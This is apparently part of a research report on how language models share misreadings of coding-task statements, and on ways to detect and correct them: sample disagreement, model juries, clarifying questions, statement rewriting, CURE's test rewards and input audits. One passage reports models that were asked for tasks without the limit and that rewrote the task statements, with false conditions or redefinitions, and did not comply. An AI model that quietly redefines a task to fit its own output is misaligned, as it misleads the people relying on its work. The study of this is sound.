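Correcting "at most" had a side effect. For the prices [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 8, both readings give 2, so the planted model should answer correctly. After training with the original model's key, the planted model increasingly gave answers like 4, as if the 9s were within the limit.

Chauhan and colleagues measured this with 50 questions whose lists did not contain the limit. The table follows the run with the largest improvement.

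| Rounds of training | Correct when the list contains the limit | Count too high when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 7% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 58% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |
| 6 | 88% | 46% |

The same problem appeared in the other three runs, where 18 to 24 percent of the answers were too high after three rounds. It did not appear with the key from the model's own code or in control runs, where the rate never exceeded 7 percent.

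The model seems to have learned a rule like "count up to the nearest value at or above the limit". In the price example, this rule gives 4 for both limits, which is right for 9 and wrong for 8. The model had not simply learned to add one to its answer, because it never counted too many on the 12 questions in which no value exceeded the limit. After three rounds in the run shown above, it counted too many in 78 percent of answers when the next larger value was one above the limit, but only 31 percent when it was two above. In 73 percent of the answers that were too high, the excess equalled the number of copies of the next larger value. In the runs with weak planting, this was true of only 36 to 53 percent of such answers.

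Chauhan and colleagues offer three explanations, which their data cannot separate:

- The training tasks were one-sided. Only 4 of the 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list without the limit. Nearly every correction therefore fitted both the right rule and the rule about the nearest value.
- The filter checked only the final answer. The researchers could parse the reasoning in 840 of the training answers. In 11 percent, the model listed a value above the limit and still reached the right count, and in 29 percent it began by stating the misreading.
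- The planting examples always took the limit from the list. The model may have learned to expect a value at the boundary and, when the limit was missing, used the next value instead.

The side effect is easy to miss. In the run above, a test made up only of questions that expose the old error would show 88 percent correct. But on the 50 questions without the limit, the number the model got right with its single most likely answer fell from 37 to 23. In the weakly planted runs, this number did not fall over three rounds, although sampled answers already showed the problem.

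Correcting the Python errors had similar but less consistent effects. After training on remainders with a negative number, the model sometimes answered 9 for −90 % 9, where the correct answer is 0. It had apparently learned to add the divisor whenever the signs differ, which is right only if the division leaves a remainder. Such answers rose from 10 percent to between 29 and 38 percent. They also rose to 19 percent in one control run, so the corrective tasks cannot be the only cause. With one of the two seeds, the model also began to round 3.5 down to 3, where Python gives 4.

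### Requests for the missing cases

If one-sided tasks cause the overcounting, adding lists that do not contain the limit should reduce it. For example, the correct answer for [4, 7, 9, 9] with a limit of 8 is 2, which contradicts the rule about the nearest value. Chauhan and colleagues therefore changed the topics in the two additional runs so that half of the "at most" requests asked for cases in which the limit is not in the list or no item costs exactly the budget.

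The model wrote 2,068 tasks for these requests. The researchers could check the call in 2,061 of them, and the list in every one of those calls contained the limit. The model often wrote the request into the task statement instead of following it in the call. Some statements said that no value equals the limit, although a value in the call did. Others redefined the task, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count".

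After either kind of rewriting, an answer key from another model can't expose the misreading. If the statement says that values equal to the limit do not count, then 2, which used to be the result of a misreading, is the correct answer for [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 9, and a competent program from any model will return it. If the statement instead says that the list will not contain the limit, but the list in the call does, the statement no longer determines the correct answer. On many of these tasks, the original model's program left out the limit too.

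One of the two runs then trained on the rewritten tasks by mistake. The filter normally discards tasks that the solver gets right all eight times, and the planted model should get lists without the limit right every time. To keep those tasks, the researchers exempted any task on which the original model's key matched the key from the generator's own code. They expected the two keys to match only if the list did not contain the limit, but the rewritten statements made them match on lists that did. In each round, the run trained on 54 to 88 tasks that contained the limit but had a key that left it out.

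Both runs corrected the misreading more slowly than the earlier strongly planted runs. After three rounds, 14 and 10 percent of their answers were right, compared with 58 and 28 percent in the earlier runs. The wrongly selected tasks may have slowed the run that kept them, but both runs also had fewer requests for the ordinary "at most" tasks that could correct the error. Neither run trained on a list without the limit, so it is still unknown whether such lists would prevent the overcounting.

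Chauhan and colleagues then gave the same requests to the original model for one round, without training it. When the request asked only for "at most" tasks, the limit was missing from 79 of 150 lists. When it asked for lists without the limit, the limit was missing from only 46 of 170. Planting therefore explains why the planted model never left the limit out, but not why a model rewrites the statement. Of the 124 tasks in which the original model included the limit against instructions, 31 had a condition that the call broke and 36 had a redefinition. Neither model added such clauses to ordinary "at most" tasks, so the clauses came from the wording of the request, not the planted misreading.

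## Ways to detect a shared misreading or break the agreement

Developers rarely know which errors to look for, except in experiments with planted misreadings. They can easily compare a model's programs with one another, but this doesn't reveal a misreading that all of them share. To catch one, developers need information from outside the model, such as another model's program, a user's answer, a worked example or a ground-truth test.

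### Disagreement between samples

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into a measure that needs no expected outputs. They sample two programs A and B independently from a model, pick a random input x, and define the model's incoherence on the task as

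I = P(A(x) ≠ B(x)).

The error E is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output for x. Whenever A and B disagree, A is wrong or B is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E.

If two of the model's programs disagree on 6 percent of inputs on average, its programs are wrong on at least 3 percent of inputs on average. But low incoherence, meaning a low rate of disagreement, doesn't imply low error. Suppose one list in ten in the price task contains a price equal to the limit, a share q of the programs read "at most" as "below", and the programs have no other faults. The error is then 0.1q and the incoherence is 0.1 × 2q(1 − q).

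| Programs with the misreading | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

Incoherence is the same whether 10 or 90 percent of the programs are wrong, and it falls to zero when all of them are wrong. It also can't show which of two readings is right.

Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. They avoided inputs written by the models because a model's code might do better on inputs from the same model. Of the tasks where the programs gave any wrong output, the programs disagreed with each other on 69 percent in MBPP and 66 percent in HumanEval. They showed no disagreement on the remaining tasks, about a third.

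A lack of disagreement was only mildly reassuring. On MBPP, the average error was 30 percent over all tasks and still 19 percent on tasks with zero incoherence. On HumanEval, the average fell from about 11 to 5 percent. Some of the remaining error on MBPP may come from arbitrary conventions in the reference programs, since its short task statements leave more unspecified.

The main cost is sampling more programs. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

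| Programs per task | Cost for all MBPP tasks | Faulty MBPP tasks detected | Faulty HumanEval tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | $22.03 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% | 82% |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54 to 81 percent on MBPP with almost no extra computation. The gains are probably smaller for shared misreadings, because more samples and more randomness also produce more isolated slips, and a task with an isolated slip counts as both faulty and detected.

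Valentin and colleagues state that their method never gives false positives. The claim holds only if each input has exactly one correct output, which their proof assumes.

### A second model

A different model may read the statement differently, so its program can expose a misreading that all of the first model's programs share. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested this on HumanEval+ with four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model wrote one program per problem. Liu ran the four programs on about 25 inputs, grouped the programs with identical outputs, and checked one from the largest group against separate tests.

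| Outputs of the four programs | Problems | Share correct | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 147 | 95.2% | 140 | 7 |
| Split | 17 | 52.9% | 9 | 8 |

A split among the four models was a useful warning, since a developer who reviewed only the 17 split problems would find 8 of the 15 failures. All four models agreed on the other 7. Voting solved fewer problems than the best single model (90.9 percent compared with 93.3 percent), although a developer may not know in advance which model is best.

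Liu did not inspect the seven unanimous failures. Some may be shared misreadings, or mistakes in geometry or arithmetic that all four models made. In others, the models may have followed a reasonable convention that the reference program did not. The programs may also have differed, but only on inputs outside the 25 that Liu used to compare them.

Liu examined the six unanimous failures among the 198 questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. In two, the grader had rejected correct answers because of their format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. On one question, for example, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the official answer was per gram. This looks more like the result of an underspecified question than an error in chemistry.

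Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In Liu's model, the probability that all M models give the same wrong answer is

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M],

where p is the probability of solving a given problem, which varies from problem to problem, and s is the probability that a model that errs gives the common wrong answer. Suppose the models are right 90 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different companies on maths and science. If s is 1, two models make the same mistake on 5.5 percent of problems, four on 3.0 percent and eight on 1.6 percent. If their errors were independent, four models would all fail on only 0.01 percent. With s at 0.5, the rate for four models falls to about 0.2 percent, so it matters a great deal whether wrong answers match.

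A panel of four models requires four generations per problem. Liu reduced this by running two models first and the other two only if the first two answers differed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this took 2.2 calls per problem and was as accurate as the full panel. However, the procedure stops early whenever the first two models share a misreading, even if the third model's answer would have exposed it.

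Other models can also supply the answer key for training, as the model without planted misreadings did for Chauhan and colleagues. Liu had two small Qwen models solve school maths problems, then trained them only on their own solutions that matched a chosen key. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500.

| Source of the answer key | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
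|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority answer | +1.5 points | +9.0 points |
| Agreement among three other models | +4.5 points | +8.5 points |
| True answers | +5.5 points | +10.5 points |

Training on the other models' answers was clearly better for the smaller model than training on its own, but not for the larger one. Liu ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The larger model's result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models tend to share their remaining errors, but it may only mean that the model's own answers were already good enough to train on.

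### Clarifying questions

A developer can also leave the model as it is and make the statement clearer. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, built a system that asks the user a question when a model's programs disagree. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and the system makes many more through small changes, such as adding or subtracting 1.
2. The model writes several programs, and the system runs them on all the inputs.
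3. If any outputs differ, the model compares the conflicting programs and writes questions about what the user wants.
4. The system adds the questions and answers to the statement, and the model writes the final program.

For instance, if a task statement calls for a sorted list without specifying the order, some programs may sort in ascending order and others in descending order, and the model can prompt the user to choose.

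Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 write several programs for each of 427 MBPP problems, whose statements average only 14.5 words. The programs gave different outputs on 140 of the problems, and GPT-4 generated an average of 2.85 questions about each of these. Ten people answered the questions, and the share of problems solved rose from 71.0 to 80.8 percent.

The people who answered the questions had seen the tests that later judged the programs. That makes sense if the aim is to imitate a user who knows what the program should do, but it means the gain depends on ground-truth information. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, reran the method with a model that answered the questions using only the examples in the statement.

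| Who answered the questions | Model and benchmark | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had seen the tests | GPT-4, MBPP | 71.0% | 80.8% |
| A language model that had seen the tests | GPT-4, MBPP | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| A language model with only the statement's examples | GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| A language model with only the statement's examples | DeepSeek-V3, MBPP+ | 79.4% | 79.9% |

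The models and benchmark versions differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, almost all of the gain disappeared when the answerer no longer knew the expected behaviour.

When all the sampled programs agree, ClarifyGPT treats the task statement as clear and returns one of them, so a misreading that appears in every sample never leads to a clarifying question.

Later studies had models decide when to ask. In ClarifyCodeBench, most models asked too few questions. When Fang and colleagues gave them all the prepared questions and answers, the models succeeded almost as often as they did with the full statement. Answers evidently help once someone has identified the right question.

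Locating an ambiguity is harder than noticing that one exists. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 about BigCodeBench statements with an unclear grammatical structure, it flagged about 98 percent of them. In 73 percent of all cases, however, it reported an ambiguity without identifying the words that caused it, which leaves the user to find them.

### Rewritten statements

Jia and colleagues' SpecFix goes further by rewriting ambiguous task statements without user input. It samples 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and runs them on the examples in the statement. If any group passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such group. Otherwise, it has the model repair a program until it passes. The model then compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the statement that favours the selected behaviour.

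In one case, SpecFix corrected a misreading that appeared in every sample. The task was to remove "repeating" connections from a graph. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept one copy of each repeated connection, but the example in the problem statement showed that every copy should be removed. Comparing the programs would not have exposed the error, because they all behaved alike, but running the example did. SpecFix added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once, and every new program was correct.

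On average, SpecFix rewrote 24 percent of the statements in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On those statements, the share of correct programs rose from about 46 to 61 percent. Over the full benchmarks, the gain averaged 3.6 percentage points across three models. Simply asking a model to find and resolve ambiguities worked worse. GPT-4o rewrote 63 percent of the HumanEval+ statements and 83 percent of the MBPP+ statements, and its success rate fell by about 2 points on each.

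Much of SpecFix's gain came from matching the examples in the problem statement. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing disagreement between programs improved the success rate by only 0.9 percent in relative terms, while matching the examples improved it by 4.2 percent and doing both improved it by 6.8 percent. Each example is a small ground-truth test, but many models ignore it when they write a program.

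The example must distinguish the two readings, though. If the price task came with only the example [4, 7, 9, 9] and the limit 8, programs with `<` and `<=` would both pass. SpecFix would then select the larger group, and if most programs used `<`, it could rewrite "at most" as "strictly below".

### Who answers when no user is present

A training run may involve thousands of tasks with no user to answer questions about them. If the same model answers its own questions, it will probably choose the reading it was already likely to choose. Another model may choose differently, but it has no more information about what the task's author wanted unless it can consult an example, a reference program or some other record of that intent.

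The lack of an answer matters less when the statement itself leaves the question open. If a statement doesn't say who wins a tie, for example, a training system can pick a rule and add it to the statement. The program and tests can then both follow that rule, as long as the model sees it both when writing the program and when writing the tests.

The same procedure is harmful when the statement is clear and the model has misread it. Changing "at most" to "strictly below" makes the statement match the program and tests, but the user wanted "at most". If the system then trains the model on the original statement paired with that program, it strengthens the misreading. An automatic rewrite therefore needs evidence that the original statement was ambiguous, and agreement or disagreement among one model's programs can't provide it.

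### Ground-truth tests in CURE's reward

Ground-truth tests supply the intended reading of a task during training without involving a user. CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains without ground-truth code, but all 4,500 of its training problems come with ground-truth tests, and both of its rewards depend on them.

For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, so the generated tests have no influence on it. CURE then treats a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests and as wrong if it fails any. It scores each generated test against the programs it has sorted in this way:

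- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs for the price task are correct, 10 implement "at most" as "below", and a ground-truth test distinguishes the two groups. The following four generated tests all use the prices [4, 7, 9, 9].

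| Limit and expected output | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, expects 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 10 | +10 |
| 9, expects 2 | 0 of 6 | 10 of 10 | −10 |
| 8, expects 2 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 9, expects 5 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The test that shares the misreading gets the lowest reward even though most of the programs pass it. If tests had been rewarded for agreement, it would have scored highest among the three tests that use the limit 9.

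This protection disappears if no ground-truth test contains the limit. Suppose 8 programs use `<`, 6 use `<=` and 2 always crash. CURE treats the first 14 as correct. Some of those 14 fail a generated test with the limit 9, whichever output it expects, so that test gets no reward. All 14 pass the test with the limit 8 and the two that crash fail it, so its reward is 2. Training then favours tests that leave the limit out, and those tests can't reveal the misreading.

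With its ground-truth tests, CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of programs by 5.3 points across the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. A simpler reward, which only checked that correct programs passed, produced more permissive tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2 percent of the correct tests under that reward and 36.5 percent under CURE's.

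In another experiment, a model trained with CURE wrote the tests used to reward a second model. After 150 updates, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. The paper describes this as label-free training, but the model that wrote the tests had learned from ground-truth tests. It proposes running CURE without any labelled data as future work.

### How many ground-truth tests are enough

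Many systems count ground-truth and generated tests together. The two-reading model shows how many ground-truth tests such a system needs. Consider only discriminating tests. Let g be the share that are ground truth, and let b be the share of the remaining tests that follow the wrong reading. A program with the right reading passes a share

g + (1 − g)(1 − b)

of the discriminating tests, and a program with the wrong reading passes (1 − g)b. The right reading earns more when

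g > (2b − 1)/(2b).

| Generated tests with the wrong reading (b) | Ground-truth share above which the right reading earns more |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None needed if b is below 50%, any if b is exactly 50% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 50% |

For example, suppose there are 16 discriminating tests, of which 6 are ground truth and 10 are generated, and 8 of the generated tests are wrong. The right program passes the 6 ground-truth tests and the 2 correct generated tests, for a total of 8. The wrong program passes the 8 wrong tests, so the two programs tie. One more ground-truth test would break the tie in favor of the right program.

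Ground-truth tests that don't distinguish the right program from the wrong one add nothing to g. Suppose a suite has 100 ground-truth tests that don't involve the limit and 10 generated tests that do, and 8 of the generated tests are wrong. The right program passes 102 tests and the wrong program passes 108. g is zero even though about 91 percent of the suite is ground truth.

The share b can also change if the model trains on its tests. With g at 0.4 and b at 0.7, the wrong program passes 42 percent of the discriminating tests and loses. If b then rises to 0.9, it passes 54 percent and wins. A ground-truth share above one half prevents this, because wrong tests can then never form a majority.

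Far fewer ground-truth tests are needed if a program receives no reward unless it passes all of them. A single test that the misreading fails is then enough to stop it from earning anything, but it is hard to know which input that test should contain. Some corrections may also carry over from one task to another, much as true answers on 1 percent of the problems were nearly enough to keep Rentschler and Roberts's model judge from collapsing. But nobody has measured how far this holds for misreadings of task statements.

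### Audits of test inputs

An audit can begin with the test inputs alone. For the price task, a short script can count how many lists contain the limit. If none do, a perfect pass rate doesn't show which reading the program follows. If all do, the tests may miss a program that overcounts. This check takes almost no work and doesn't depend on the expected outputs, but someone must first suspect a misreading at the limit.

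The next step is to test both sides of that boundary. The table uses the prices [4, 7, 9, 9]. It includes the rule that Chauhan and colleagues' model seemed to learn after correction, which is to count up to the nearest value at or above the limit.

| Limit | "At most" | "Below" | Up to the nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A limit of 9 exposes the original misreading, and a limit of 8 exposes the overcorrection. An auditor should report the results for each limit separately, because the average can improve while results on one kind of input get worse.

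The same approach works for other conventions. Each row below pairs an input on which two readings agree with one on which they differ.

| Suspected choice | Readings agree | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Second smallest value, counting from 1 or 0 | [5, 5, 5] gives 5 | [3, 5, 7, 9] gives 5 or 7 |
| Halves round up or to the nearest even number | 3.5 gives 4 | 2.5 gives 3 or 2 |
| Remainder takes the sign of the divisor or of the number divided | 7 divided by 3 gives 1 | −7 divided by 3 gives 2 or −1 |
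| Removing duplicates keeps one copy or none | [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] or [1, 3] |

An auditor can find more things to check in Fang and colleagues' list of ten types of ambiguity, which includes units, tie-breaking rules, and whether several updates happen one by one or all at once. Making small changes to inputs, as ClarifyGPT does, can also help find boundaries. For example, adding 1 to the limit 8 produces the input that separates the two readings of "at most". Automatic changes can break a task's rules, such as a requirement that parentheses balance, so the auditor must also check that each input is valid.

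Human review is more expensive, and which problems to review depends on the aim. In Liu's experiment, about one in two split problems had a wrong program, compared with one in 21 unanimous problems. Reviewing split problems finds errors faster, but only reviewing unanimous ones can find the errors that agreement hides. A random sample of unanimous problems also gives an estimate of how common those errors are. If reviewers check 300 such problems and find no shared misreading, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent, provided they would have recognised one.

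That condition is hard to meet, because people misread task statements too, and seeing a plausible program may lead them to accept the interpretation it implements. Reviewers should therefore work out the expected output before they look at the model's answer, for the same reason that a test writer should not see the program.
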